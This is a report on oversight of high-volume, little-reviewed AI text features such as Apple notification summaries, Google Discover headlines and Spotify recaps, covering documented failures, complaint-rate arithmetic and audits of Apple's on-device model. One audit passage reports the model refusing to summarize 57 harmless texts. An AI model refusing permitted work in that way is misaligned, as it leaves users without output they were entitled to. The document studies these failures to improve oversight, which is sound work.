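# Oversight of AI features that produce huge numbers of minor outputs nobody reviews

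## What these features are and why nobody reads their output

Many apps and websites now show short pieces of text that a generative model writes and no employee reads, before or after it appears. A generative model is software that produces new text in response to instructions. For example, a phone condenses six messages into one line, or a shop adds a phrase about why a backpack suits a particular customer. This text is such a small part of the product that most users wouldn't mention it when describing what the product does. But companies produce millions of these pieces, and some are wrong. Overseeing them means finding out how many are wrong and how badly, and making sure somebody has the job of fixing them.

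An artifact is a single output of a generative feature as the user sees it, such as a caption, poll, headline or summary. A low-salience feature is one whose individual artifacts draw little attention from users, managers or the press. The stakes can still be high. For example, a one-line summary of a message could attribute a positive medical test to the wrong person. That would be a tail failure, a rare artifact that does far more harm than the feature's ordinary errors.

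Prevalence can mean the share of artifacts that are faulty or the share of views that go to faulty artifacts. The two can differ widely. If a feature produces 1,000 headlines and the one false headline draws half of all views, prevalence is 0.1% by artifact and 50% by view.

### The main kinds

Some of this text appears ahead of other people's writing. Apple Intelligence, the set of AI functions on Apple's devices, summarizes notifications, messages and emails without the user asking, according to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*. Google Discover, the personalized feed in Google's smartphone app, puts generated headlines over publishers' articles. Google first described this as a test on a "subset of Discover users", MobileSyrup (2025) reported. Google has since made it a regular feature because, it told The Verge, it "performs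 well for user satisfaction", according to 9to5Google.

Other artifacts fill a space that used to be empty. Facebook, LinkedIn and Microsoft Office generate alt text, the image description that a blind person's screen reader speaks aloud, according to the American Foundation for the Blind's article *Beyond Alt Text* (2025). *Generative Engine Optimization* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pinterest model that looks at a picture and produces phrases people might type to find it, such as "garden party outfit ideas". Spotify's "About the Song", in beta since February 2026, assembles short song backgrounds from articles across the internet, according to TechRadar's *Pop singer Lorde slammed Spotify’s AI ‘About the Song’ feature* (2026). Amazon gives sellers a tool that drafts whole product listings, and according to an undated Amazon guide, its AI tools account for more than 70%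 of the required product attributes in the store. Retailers also use AI to summarize customer reviews; *End-to-End Aspect-Guided Review Summarization at Scale* (2025) reports a live test of such summaries on a large shopping site.

Other features generate text meant to get users to tap, such as polls under news articles and suggested questions. *AIGQ* (Xu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail a model that suggests searches on the homepage of Taobao, Alibaba's shopping app, before the shopper has typed anything. Taobao also generates a short reason for each recommended product. One that passed review reads, in the English version given in the *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025), "Roam mountains rivers backpack journey companion." *CARTS* (2025) covers generated titles for rows of products, such as "Sleek and high-performance MacBook Pro and Air". The largest published count is for a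 related feature described in Spotify's *Inside the Archive*, personal recaps made up of short stories about notable days in a user's listening year.

| Kind | Example | Published scale | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions and image descriptions | Search phrases for Pinterest images | "Billions" of images in the paper's abstract, "hundreds of millions" in its conclusion | Zhang and colleagues |
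| Notification summaries | Apple Intelligence | Hundreds of millions of devices | The Decoder |
| Rewritten headlines | Google Discover | A "subset" of users in 2025, no number | MobileSyrup |
| Polls and suggested questions | Taobao search suggestions | "Billion-user scale"; no figure for polls | Xu and colleagues |
| Song and product descriptions | Amazon listings by independent sellers | More than 12 million in 2025; no figure for songs | Amazon |
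| Review summaries | A three-week test, March 2025 | 493,208 products | *End-to-End Aspect-Guided Review Summarization at Scale* |
| Recommendation text and recaps | Spotify's 2025 listening reports | 1.4 billion reports for about 350 million users | Spotify |

Most of these figures come from the companies themselves, and they count different things. Only the Amazon and Spotify rows come close to counting artifacts. A device may show dozens of summaries a day, and a Pinterest image gets five to seven phrases.

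### One artifact from source to screen

Spotify's recaps are a good example because the company's engineers have described nearly every step of the process. One example is a listener's "Biggest Discovery Day", the day on which that person played the most artists for the first time.

It begins with source content, here a year of listening records. Software ran a ranked set of rules over the records and picked up to five days for each user. A person could have compared the chosen day with the listener's records at this point, but with 350 million listeners nobody was going to do that one by one. (A timezone bug did in fact pick the wrong day for some people, and the model produced a confident story about it anyway.)

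The chosen day was then added to a queue, which triggered the generation. On Taobao the trigger is a burst of clicks or searches; on an iPhone it is an incoming notification. At a newspaper, an editor would approve a piece at roughly this point. Managers approve a generative feature once, and that approval covers everything it later produces.

The next step is the prompt, which contains the instructions and data that the model receives. Spotify's prompt had a fixed part, which set the tone and ruled out subjects such as drugs and violence, and a variable part with the day's listening log, a block of ready-made statistics, the user's country and that user's earlier reports. Staff worked on the wording for more than three months and compared many trial outputs. They read templates and test cases closely, but nobody read the completed prompt for an individual listener before it went to the model.

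Spotify had a larger model produce reference reports, had people review a "gold" selection of them, and trained a smaller, cheaper model to match. The smaller model then ran for four days without a pause and produced 1.4 billion reports. That is about 4,000 a second, too fast for anyone to read them as they came out. The dashboards for the run tracked progress and reliability.

Filtering came afterwards. Judge models, which are language models that decide whether another model's artifact is faulty, graded a random sample of about 165,000 reports, or roughly one in 8,500. These judges were larger models. Staff reviewed a targeted selection, searched the stored reports for the same kinds of fault and deleted the bad ones in bulk. A person was most likely to see a finished report at this stage, but probably no one on staff read any given listener's report.

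Pinterest filters every phrase in six steps, according to Zhang and colleagues: extracting the phrases from the raw output, removing explicit text, running a classifier for trademark problems, tone and search intent, evaluating fairness, tagging the language, and merging near-duplicates. None of these steps compares the phrase with the picture, though a separate ranking model later scores how well they fit. Human experts rated the phrases for 140 images.

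Then the artifact appears on a screen, and the listener is probably the first person ever to read it.

After that, the company mostly receives data on user behavior. Xu and colleagues reward their model based on the predicted chance of a click and on checks of wording, length and repetition, and they retrain it daily on fresh data. Clicks are a reasonable sign of interest but a poor sign of accuracy, since a false headline may well draw more taps than the accurate one it replaced. The published business results are similarly limited. *CARTS* reports a 6.28% rise in the rate at which shoppers add goods to their carts, and the live test of review summaries checked for harm only to revenue and page speed. Somebody could read a handful of outputs alongside these metrics every week, but nothing in the metrics would prompt them to.

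### What keeps the output out of sight

Volume only partly explains why mistakes in these outputs go unnoticed. A newspaper website also publishes a great deal, but its mistakes get noticed because thousands of people see the same page and any of them can point out an error. A personalized output goes to only one person. A listener who gets an odd report can't compare it with anyone else's and may take it for a one-off.

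Taobao prepares its recommendation text in advance because generating a reason for every pairing of shopper and product would be too slow and expensive. It stores one line for each matching pair of interest and product, and looks the line up when needed. A single bad line could therefore reach every shopper with that interest, though each would see it separately.

Many artifacts also disappear quickly. A notification summary disappears when the user swipes it away, and Taobao's cache of suggested searches holds only the last few runs for each user. Unless the company keeps a separate copy, nothing is left to examine a week later. Spotify kept copies in a database its staff could search, which let it trace the timezone bug.

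Text generated on the device is even harder to access. Apple's summaries come from a model of about three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that runs on the phone or laptop, so the text doesn't have to reach a server. For *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), the non-profit AI Forensics had to feed test passages through the interface Apple offers app developers. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), a second audit that used the same interface, limits its claims to the model developers can reach. Neither audit examined summaries that users had received.

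Some output has hardly any human readers because it is meant for machines. Engadget's *Instagram is generating SEO-bait headlines for its users' posts* reports that Instagram has been generating titles for users' posts. These titles sit in the page's code and show up only in search results, so a user who never searches for their own posts would not see them. Pinterest's phrases are also meant to help search engines and AI assistants find its pictures.

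Even attentive readers often can't check an output because they don't have access to the original. Alt text is the clearest example. AFB imagines a caption about "a group of people smiling at a party" on a picture of three people in suits at a funeral. A blind user would have no reason to doubt the caption, though a sighted user would laugh at it. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), a paper on 3D modeling for blind and low-vision makers, reviews research in which blind and low-vision users developed their own checking strategies but still found errors hard to detect. Some also thought the AI was more authoritative than it was.

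Sighted readers have a milder form of the same problem. A summary is meant to save them from opening the message, and if they scroll past a rewritten headline, they never see the publisher's. Labels help only a little. MobileSyrup found that in late 2025 Discover showed its AI notice only after a reader tapped "See more", and that the notice didn't specify whether the headline, the summary or both were generated. A reader could easily blame the publisher for the AI's mistakes. Apple has been more open, and now puts a "Summarized by Apple Intelligence" footer on summarized news notifications, according to 9to5Mac. Readers may also be seeing a trial that few people know about. Google told the Columbia Journalism Review that it runs tens of thousands of live experiments a year (*The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO*, 2026).

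### What it would cost to read everything

Suppose a feature, which this report calls the example feature, produces 10 million outputs a day, of which 1 in 1,000 is wrong and 1 in 1,000,000 is seriously wrong. These numbers are invented for illustration.

On an average day the feature produces 10,000 errors, 10 of them grave. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each artifact, reading one day's 10 million artifacts takes about 83,000 hours. The company would need around 10,400 reviewers working eight-hour shifts every day for a feature that most of its users barely notice.

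The work would also be very dull, and probably few reviewers would still be paying attention when a grave error appeared. Each reviewer would check 960 artifacts per shift and see about one error on average. A grave error would appear about once every 1,040 shifts, or a little over four years at 250 working days a year.

An error rate of 1 in 1,000 is not pessimistic. Spotify uses the same rate to explain why it needed automated checks. At 0.1%, its 1.4 billion reports would include about 1.4 million broken ones. Reading all 1.4 billion at 30 seconds each would have taken nearly 12 million hours, and the company calls human review at that scale "impossible". On Taobao, human evaluators passed 95.8% of the recommendation texts from the best model tested, so about 1 in 24 failed. That failure rate is not directly comparable with Spotify's 0.1%, because a text could fail for clumsy wording or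 irrelevance as well as for a false claim, and the test measured the model rather than what shoppers finally saw. The *RecGPT Technical Report* calls large-scale manual evaluation impractical because of its cost and the time it takes.

Some features produce few enough outputs for people to read them all. Amazon's 12 million listings a year are about 33,000 a day, which a team of 34 could read at 30 seconds each. Sellers already see each draft before it goes live, and Amazon says they accept the generated content with little or no editing about 90% of the time. That could be because the drafts are good or because sellers have stopped reading them.

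## Documented failures and how each was discovered

Errors in features that get little attention usually become public when someone outside the company posts a screenshot or writes a letter. The five cases below date from October 2023 to July 2026 and involve a poll, phone notifications, news headlines, search titles and song notes. One company switched its feature off within days of the complaint, and another made its feature permanent.

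### Microsoft Start's poll

Microsoft Start was a news website and app that republished other publishers' articles under license. Microsoft's software generated polls from the content of these articles and displayed them alongside. The polls were there to hold readers' attention, because engaged readers are more likely to respond to advertisements, according to The Conversation's *Do you trust AI to write the news?*

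In late October 2023 the site carried a Guardian article about the death of Lilie James, a 21-year-old water polo coach, at a school in Sydney. Information Age reported that the poll next to it read "What do you think is the reason behind the woman's death?" and offered murder, accident or suicide as answers.

The software applied a poll format that works for many stories to one where it was grotesque, though nothing in the poll was false. As The Conversation points out, a poll on the likely outcome of a sports fixture would have done no harm. Any editor would have seen the problem. A crude rule withholding polls from articles about deaths would probably have caught it too, but Microsoft either had no such rule or had one that didn't work.

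Readers were the first to notice Microsoft's AI-generated poll about a woman's death, and many of them blamed the Guardian. One commenter named the reporter and wanted them sacked for the poll, according to Neowin's *The Guardian battles controversy over offensive AI-backed poll, blames Microsoft for it*. The reporter had nothing to do with it. The poll was labelled "Insights from AI", but Windows Central's *It's another AI failure for Microsoft News* found that some readers thought the newspaper was blaming AI to hide its own responsibility. Microsoft took the poll down, but the angry comments stayed up for a time, according to Ars Technica's *Inserted AI-generated Microsoft poll about woman's death rankles The Guardian* (2023).

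On Tuesday, October 31, Anna Bateson, chief executive of the Guardian Media Group, wrote to Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Her letter, quoted in Axios' *Microsoft launches probe after AI poll on woman's death sparks blowback* (2023), shows that the Guardian had previously asked Microsoft not to apply experimental generative AI to its journalism. Bateson wrote that the poll could distress James's family and had damaged the reputations of the newspaper and its reporters. She wanted Microsoft to add a note accepting full responsibility, to get the Guardian's approval before using such tools beside its articles again, and to label generated material clearly. The label "Insights from AI" didn't meet that last demand because it didn't identify the AI as Microsoft's.

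This particular poll can't have been up for more than a few days. How long Microsoft had been running such polls is another matter. The statement it gave Axios on the Wednesday contained no start date and no count of polls published, so an outsider couldn't tell whether this was the first bad one or the hundredth. Microsoft said that it had switched off its generated polls on all news articles and was investigating the cause. That was a drastic remedy for one bad poll, though hardly a costly one for a feature few readers would miss. (The company's news pages had already had two embarrassing AI failures that August and September.)

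### Apple's notification summaries

Apple released Apple Intelligence in late October 2024 and brought it to Britain that December. The software condenses multiple alerts from one app into a single line, with the items separated by semicolons. The line appears under the app's name, so a summary of BBC alerts looks like something the BBC wrote.

The earliest false news summary to attract attention seems to be one in a screenshot that Ken Schwencke, an editor at the investigative newsroom ProPublica, posted in November 2024, according to *Apple to Reportedly Take Another Stab at Mixing AI and News* (Pearl, 2026). The summary combined three New York Times alerts from November 21 and began "Netanyahu arrested", but the newspaper had reported that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. The BBC later reported on the screenshot but could not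 verify it independently.

In December, users received an AI summary of BBC news that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was accused of murdering the healthcare executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. The rest of the summary, on Syria and South Korea, was accurate, which probably made the false part more convincing. The BBC complained to Apple, and Apple declined to comment.

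Two more false alerts followed on one Friday in January 2025, both described in the BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final*. The first was wrong because Littler had won his semi-final the night before but had yet to play the final. The second, a summary of BBC Sport alerts, correctly listed him as facing Michael van Gerwen in the final, but also included the line "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay." Nadal is Spanish, and the underlying story appeared to be about the Brazilian player João Lucas Reis da Silva.

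These errors occur partly because the model has very little text to work with. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* explains that the model sees only the notification, which is already short, and shortens it further. If it drops one word from an alert about a semi-final, the summary can make Littler the champion. The error about Nadal is harder to explain. Tom's Guide's *Apple Intelligence caught spewing false news headlines again* reports that neither "Rafael" nor "Nadal" appears in the BBC's article. Presumably the model learned the name in training and used it in place of a less famous one.

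The BBC could not easily look for these errors itself. It noted that most people's summaries are probably unique, because each phone summarizes whatever alerts have arrived on it and sports fans choose which sports to follow. An editor checking the newsroom's own phones might have found nothing wrong. Users could report a bad summary to Apple from their device, but Apple did not disclose how many had.

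Apple first publicly acknowledged the problem in January, when it offered only a better label, according to Silicon UK's *Apple Suspends AI-Generated News Notifications After Errors*. Until then, the only sign that a model had written the text was a small icon of an arrow and two lines, heise online's *Confusing AI summaries* reports. A better label would have told readers that a model was responsible for the errors, but it would not have made the summaries more accurate.

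The errors continued. Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, posted a summary of his own paper's alerts that falsely reported that Pete Hegseth had lost his job and that the Senate had confirmed Pam Bondi and Marco Rubio to the cabinet. The next day's summary reported that the Senate had confirmed Rubio's successor as senator, Pearl writes, although Florida's governor had picked the successor. News organizations had complained "vigorously", Fowler wrote in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poisoned Apple*, but had no power over how the phone summarized their alerts.

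Apple then relented and released an update that suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps but left them running for everything else (MacRumors, *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News*, 2025). Apple also put the remaining summaries in italics, added a warning about errors to the settings page and let users turn summaries off for a single app from the lock screen. The update came about eleven weeks after the feature's release and eight weeks after the Netanyahu alert.

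Apple brought news summaries back in a test version of iOS 26 in July 2025 and released them to the public that autumn. News and entertainment was the only category with a warning. AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26* quotes it: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information." 9to5Mac's *Here's what Apple Intelligence summarized news notifications look like on iOS 26* reports that users also got a one-time prompt to continue with the summaries or turn them off. Apple had also been improving the underlying models, but the test version still produced the summary "Cannabis smells everywhere; Ozzy Osbourne's influence on heavy metal; smell and age intelligence". heise online observed that the points in this summary were true but made little sense.

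There is some evidence that the summaries improved. Ryan Christoffel of 9to5Mac used to notice about one inaccurate summary a week across all his apps, but a month after the feature's public return he couldn't recall any since. He had also found no reports of new controversies, even though many more people owned phones that could run the feature. If he was reading as closely as before, the drop is too large to be luck, but he was only one user and wasn't keeping a count. In August 2026 the summaries were still running with their red warning, and Apple was reportedly negotiating with publishers to license news for its voice assistant, according to Pearl.

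The programmer Simon Willison (2024) drew the stricter conclusion from the Mangione alert that it is irresponsible to have a language model summarize headlines without human review. On a phone, that would rule out headline summaries entirely, since the only person available to review a summary is the user it might mislead.

### Google Discover's headlines

In December 2025, staff at The Verge, a technology news site whose articles appear in Google Discover, published a collection of headlines that Discover had generated.

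One generated headline read "Steam Machine price revealed", but Valve had not announced a price for the Steam Machine, its gaming computer. The Ars Technica article underneath explained why buyers shouldn't expect it to cost as little as a console. Another generated headline, "BG3 players exploit children", appeared on a PC Gamer article about a trick involving child characters in the video game *Baldur's Gate 3*. Those words arguably had some basis in the article, but a reader who didn't recognize the abbreviation would have taken it for a crime story.

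In January 2026 The Verge reported a worse AI-generated headline, "US reverses foreign drone ban". It linked to a PCMag article explaining that the ban still stood, so anyone who read only the headline was left with the false belief the article was written to correct.

These headlines are four or five words long, so there is room for "price" but not for "don't expect". Human headline writers work under similar limits, but they have usually read the article and expect a complaint if they get it wrong.

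Some users had been seeing the headlines for weeks, if not longer, before the December report. Google did nearly the opposite of what Microsoft had done, keeping the feature and moving it from experiment to permanent status. The user satisfaction it cited in defense may be genuine, but satisfaction measures can miss this kind of error, because a reader who believes the drone ban is over and never opens the article has no reason to be dissatisfied.

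### Instagram's titles for search engines

The technology site 404 Media reported on Instagram's hidden titles in December 2025. Jeff VanderMeer, who wrote the novel *Annihilation*, had posted a video of a rabbit eating a banana, without a caption. In search results, the post appeared under the title "Meet the Bunny Who Loves Eating Bananas, A Nutritious Snack For Your Pet". A public library in Massachusetts had posted the cover of *Annihilation*, which is about an expedition into a deadly wilderness, to advertise a group reading. Its post was titled "Join Jeff VanderMeer on a Thrilling Beachside Adventure".

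The titles were cheerful, like those of pages written to rank well in searches. When a post had no text to summarize, the model made up a pitch. The title over VanderMeer's post made it look as if he had recommended bananas as pet food, which he had not.

At first it wasn't clear which company had written the titles. Google told 404 Media that it was only displaying text supplied by Instagram. Meta, which owns Instagram, confirmed that it had recently begun generating titles for search results and said they might not always be fully accurate. It pointed users to a setting that keeps their posts out of search engines. That setting removes the whole listing along with the false title, so it is a poor option for a library that wants people to find its event.

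### Spotify's song notes

In July 2026, about five months after the beta of "About the Song" began, the singer Lorde publicly criticized the feature, and TechRadar covered her complaint.

Most listeners can't judge a note about why somebody wrote a song, but the songwriter can, so Lorde is an unusually well-informed critic. Her complaint is weaker evidence of technical failure than the other cases, because a musician can object to a machine explaining her work even when every sentence matches a published article. Articles can also be wrong about a song, and notes assembled from them repeat their mistakes and guesses. A check that compares a note only with its sources would catch none of them.

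### Four ways the text went wrong

The errors fall roughly into four groups by mechanism. The table leaves out Lorde's complaint, which was about the feature itself, and two cabinet items in Fowler's first screenshot, because classifying them would require guessing how the original alerts were worded.

| What appeared | What lay behind it | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| A poll on how Lilie James died | A news report of a death | Template applied to unsuitable content |
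| "Netanyahu arrested" | A warrant for his arrest | Compression that changed the meaning |
| Littler as darts champion | His win in the semi-final | Compression that changed the meaning |
| "Steam Machine price revealed" | An article on what the price might be | Compression that changed the meaning |
| "US reverses foreign drone ban" | An article explaining that the ban stood | Compression that reversed the meaning |
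| "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" | News about a man accused of a shooting | Probably confusion of one event with another |
| The Senate confirming Rubio's successor | An appointment by Florida's governor | Confusion of one event with another |
| Rafael Nadal coming out as gay | A story about another tennis player | Confusion of one person with another |
| Bananas as a nutritious snack for pets | A video with no caption | Invention where the source had no text |

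Some of these failures fit more than one category. If Nadal's name did not appear in the alerts, it was an invention as well as a confusion. The banana title is also a kind of template error, because the model apparently had to produce a search-friendly title whether or not the post contained anything to base one on.

Sorting the failures by mechanism is still useful because it shows what kind of check could have caught each one. Comparing the summary with the alert would have exposed the error in "Netanyahu arrested", since the alert reported an arrest warrant, not an arrest. Comparing Microsoft's poll with the article would not have exposed a problem, because the poll made no claim that the article could contradict. A reviewer would have had to ask whether the article should have a poll at all.

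Compression errors are also hard to prevent with a list of forbidden words, because "won", "reverses" and "revealed" are ordinary headline words that would be correct for other articles. A more fluent model doesn't necessarily help readers notice the errors either, because a smoothly written false headline looks just like a true one. By contrast, the cannabis summary was so garbled that a reader could tell something had gone wrong.

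### Who found the errors

People outside the companies brought all five cases to public attention, and most of these people already had an audience. Schwencke and Fowler were journalists who knew what the alerts should have said. The BBC could report Apple's errors to its own readers, and The Verge could report Google's. VanderMeer is a well-known novelist, and Lorde is a pop star. Microsoft's poll is the partial exception, because ordinary readers complained first, but Microsoft gave an explanation only after the head of a media group wrote to its president.

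Reported cases are therefore not a random sample of failures. An error is more likely to become known if it concerns a famous person, fits in a screenshot, can be disproved in a few seconds, or attributes a false statement to an organization with its own press office. Nearly all nine errors in the table meet several of these conditions. Four of them are compression errors, but we can infer little from this about how common such errors are among all the artifacts these features produce.

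If the example feature produced 10 million artifacts a day for 80 days, roughly as long as Apple's news summaries ran before the suspension, it would make 800,000 errors, 800 of them grave. Pearl describes six false news summaries from Apple's first run. Six published examples would be less than 1% of the example feature's grave errors, but a feature a hundred times safer, with only eight grave errors in the same period, could also produce six published examples. Press coverage can therefore show that a type of failure happens, but not how often.

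Outsiders found all five cases, but companies may also find failures themselves. When staff catch and delete a bad output, the public usually doesn't hear about it. Spotify's timezone bug is public because the company's engineers chose to write about it, and other companies may have caught similar faults without disclosing them. The record therefore overstates the role of outsiders to some degree, but measuring how much would require internal logs that companies seldom publish.

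Errors in private text are probably the largest gap in the record. The BBC mentioned reports that Apple's summaries of emails and text messages were also occasionally inaccurate. A false summary of a relative's message has only one reader, and posting a screenshot of it would make a private family matter public. A summary that omits the important part is even harder to notice, because everything it does include may be true. One commenter on the MacRumors article about the suspension mentioned turning off all summaries after they omitted critical information from messages. Apple's suspension did not cover messages.

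## Why user complaints miss most errors

A user's complaint can improve a feature only if the user notices an error and bothers to report it, and the report reaches someone who can correct the feature or switch it off. Some errors drop out at each step, and because these losses multiply, very few errors make it through every step.

### The complaint chain

A simple formula describes the process:

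useful reports = errors × share noticed × share reported × share that reaches someone able to act

The example feature makes 10,000 errors a day. Suppose users notice 5% of them and report 1% of those they notice, and 20% of reports reach someone who can act on them. These percentages are hypothetical, like the feature. Users would then notice 500 errors a day and report five, and on average one of those reports would reach someone who can act on it. If reports arrive at random, about 37% of days would have no such report.

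Doubling any of the three percentages doubles the result, but some have much more room to rise than others.

| Change to the assumptions | Useful reports a day |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Every report reaches someone able to act | 5 |
| Users notice every error | 20 |
| Users report every error they notice | 100 |
| Users report every error they notice, and every report gets through | 500 |

A company that only wants more reports should work on the reporting rate, which starts at only 1%. A button next to each artifact might help. But under these assumptions, even the best possible complaint system, shown in the last row, would miss 9,500 errors a day. Finding most of the errors depends mainly on the share that users notice, which is also the hardest for the company to change.

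The real percentages could be quite different. If all three are triple the assumed values, the company gets 27 useful reports a day, or one for every 370 errors. If all three are a third of the assumed values, it gets one every 27 days.

The example feature also makes 10 grave errors a day. At the same rates, a useful report of a grave error would arrive once every 1,000 days. People are probably more likely to notice and report grave errors, so suppose they notice half of them and report 10% of those they notice. The company would then get a useful report about every ten days, during which the feature would make 100 grave errors.

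The company also can't estimate the number of errors from the number of complaints. One useful report a day could come from 10,000 errors at the first set of rates, or from 100 errors if users notice half of them and report 10% of those. A manager who sees few complaints can't tell whether the feature makes few errors or users aren't noticing them.

There is little public evidence on how often users report errors or what happens to those reports. Researchers have done more work on whether users can notice errors.

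### Errors that look like correct answers

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, an August 2026 audit, measured whether wrong answers look different from right ones. It tested the version of Apple's small on-device language model that Apple (2025) opened to app developers. Outsiders can't test the specially tuned version that writes the summaries users see.

The auditors collected 3,019 short answers that the model had given with high stated confidence. Of these, 858 were right and 2,161 were wrong. For each answer, they measured 15 features that a user could see, such as length, readability, amount of hedging and stated confidence. They then trained a classifier to separate right answers from wrong ones using only those features.

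The auditors scored the classifier by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be right than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect classifier scores 1.0, and random guessing scores 0.5.

The classifier scored 0.55, with a margin of error from about 0.53 to 0.57, and a more elaborate one scored 0.57. The visible features therefore carry a faint signal, but it is too faint to use, because the auditors had set 0.60 as the lowest score at which a filter would be even marginally useful.

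The Apple model's errors were harder to detect than those of two of the three similar models tested, Meta's Llama (which scored 0.59) and Mistral's Ministral (0.64). Google's Gemma scored 0.54, slightly below Apple's model, so the paper's figures don't quite support its claim that the Apple model's errors were the hardest to detect. Errors without a visible sign are probably a common problem in small models.

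The audit suggests that people who don't already know the facts get almost no help from the text in spotting errors. It doesn't show that users never notice errors, since it included no test with users and the classifier had no information about the subject of any answer. A darts fan who knows that the final hasn't been played yet, for example, can spot a false result whatever the wording.

A confidence score next to each answer wouldn't have helped users notice errors either. On factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8 out of 100, and it was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

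The model did especially badly on questions with a false premise, such as a question about a property of something that doesn't exist. It confidently made up answers to 69% of 110 such questions, compared with between 7% and 26% for the other three models. Apple's model did decline other requests, as the summarization test below shows, but it seldom identified questions that had no answer. A model may similarly make up content when a product requires it to write a title for a post that contains no text.

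The model did better at summarizing. The auditors gave it 310 texts, including emails and news articles, and 86% of its summaries were grounded, meaning the source text supported them. This was the best result of the four models, but about one summary in seven still contained something the source didn't support. A judge model made these ratings. A second judge model agreed with it 88% of the time, and no person checked either.

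One in seven is more than a hundred times the example feature's error rate. It would be wrong to apply that figure to the summaries on people's phones, because Apple's tuned version may well do better. The auditors also didn't record which build of the model they tested, and Apple has introduced a third generation of its models.

The model also refused to summarize 57 of the 310 texts, although all of them were harmless. A refusal is the easiest of these failures for a user to notice, because the summary is missing. It is also probably the least harmful, since the user can still read the original.

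### Asking the model five times

The auditors also tried a check that doesn't rely on users. They asked the model each question five times, with some randomness in its word choice, and accepted an answer only if the five attempts agreed closely enough. The reasoning is that invented answers tend to vary more between attempts than facts the model has learned.

On 76 false-premise questions, this cut confidently invented answers from 57 (75%) to two (3%). The auditors' percentages for 103 ordinary factual questions work out as follows.

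| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 44 | 59 | 0 |
| Five attempts, answer only on agreement | 24 | 5 | 74 |

The check removed 54 wrong answers and 20 right ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the product does when it has no answer. A phone can show the original message, so withholding a doubtful summary delays the user by a few seconds. A shopping site that needs a title above every row of products would have to use a generic one like "Laptops", which also seems acceptable.

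The main drawback is the extra computing. The example feature would have to generate 50 million texts a day to publish at most 10 million. On a phone, the repeated attempts use battery power and can delay the result, so the auditors suggest using the check only when the stakes are high.

Signals that required fewer resources did worse. Response length, for example, had an AUROC of 0.51 on factual questions and 0.68 on math problems. Agreement among five attempts had AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.79, respectively.

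Comparing repeated answers can't catch an error that the model makes every time, which may be why five wrong answers passed the check. It is also unclear how well the check would work on summaries, which the audit did not test. Short answers are easy to compare, but five accurate summaries of one email could all use different words and emphasize different points, so somebody would have to decide which differences matter.

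### Bias that no single summary reveals

Some faults exist only as patterns across many outputs, so a user could check every summary on their own phone against the original and still have nothing to report.

AI Forensics found a fault of this kind in February 2026, using the same developer version of Apple's model. The group had the model summarize 200 generated news stories in which the protagonist's ethnicity varied. The summaries mentioned ethnicity 53% of the time when the protagonist was White and 64% when the protagonist was Black. For Hispanic and Asian protagonists, AppleInsider reports figures of 86% and 89%.

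The model mentions a person's ethnicity less often when the person is White. Each summary can still be accurate, and a one-line summary can reasonably include ethnicity or leave it out, so the fault is visible only when somebody counts the mentions across many summaries.

A user would need about 45 summaries of stories about White people and another 45 about Hispanic or Asian people to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between rates of 53% and 80%, by the usual statistical standard. Detecting the smaller gap between White and Black protagonists would take about 310 of each. The user would also have to keep every original and know in advance what to count, which hardly anyone does with their notifications.

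The gender test used 70,000 short texts about people at work in which a pronoun could refer to more than one person. For example, a text might mention a doctor and a nurse, then use "she" without making clear which one is meant. A careful summary would keep the ambiguity. The model picked one of the two in 77% of its summaries, and 67% of those choices followed gender stereotypes.

About 52% of all the summaries therefore added a stereotyped detail, and about 25% added one that went against the stereotype. The remaining 23% added nothing. If the added details had been random, about half of them would have matched the stereotype, instead of two-thirds.

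These errors are a little easier to notice than the ones about ethnicity, because each summary specifies something the text left open. A reader who knows that the nurse is a man would see the mistake. Other readers would probably find a female nurse so natural that they wouldn't think to check.

AI Forensics also ran tests with 900 ambiguous texts about other social traits. AppleInsider lists age, disability, religion and nationality among the traits in the study. Apple's model invented a connection in 15% of cases, and 72% of those connections followed a stereotype. A Google model a third of its size did so in 6% of cases, and 59% of those connections were stereotyped, according to The Decoder. Apple's model therefore invented stereotyped connections about three times as often, which suggests that small size alone doesn't explain the problem.

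The researchers constructed all these texts. AppleInsider quotes their description of the test scenarios as "synthetic constructions designed to probe specific bias dimensions" and considers the ambiguous pronouns the study's biggest flaw, because real messages may seldom contain them. That is a fair objection to using 77% or 52% as an estimate of how often the fault occurs on people's phones, but a weaker one to the finding that the model leans toward stereotypes when a text leaves it room to guess. The ethnicity result doesn't depend on ambiguous pronouns.

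Similar evidence comes from text closer to ordinary use. *First Impressions* (2026), a paper on AI summaries in online shopping, cites a study in which Kelly and colleagues found gender bias and stereotypes among 10,000 AI-generated product descriptions on eBay. A shopper who reads only the description of a toolbox can't know how readers are addressed in the other 9,999.

The same paper cites research in which people who read summaries of social media discussions came to believe that a polarized thread was balanced. Such a summary might contain no false sentence that a reader could report.

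Users notice almost none of these faults. A better reporting button would not help, because the evidence is spread across thousands of people who each have only one piece.

### When the user saw the event

People who already know what happened should be the best at spotting errors in a summary, because they can compare it with what they remember instead of relying on clues in the wording.

This matters most when a summary leaves something out. If a summary of a street video omits a collision, the rest can still read well, and someone who relies on it has no reason to open the video.

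Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* reports that in one case out of four, models could not identify basic details such as whether an officer had drawn a gun. Olga Russakovsky, who led the research, attributes the errors to training on staged, well-lit video, which looks very different from grainy, fast-moving bodycam footage.

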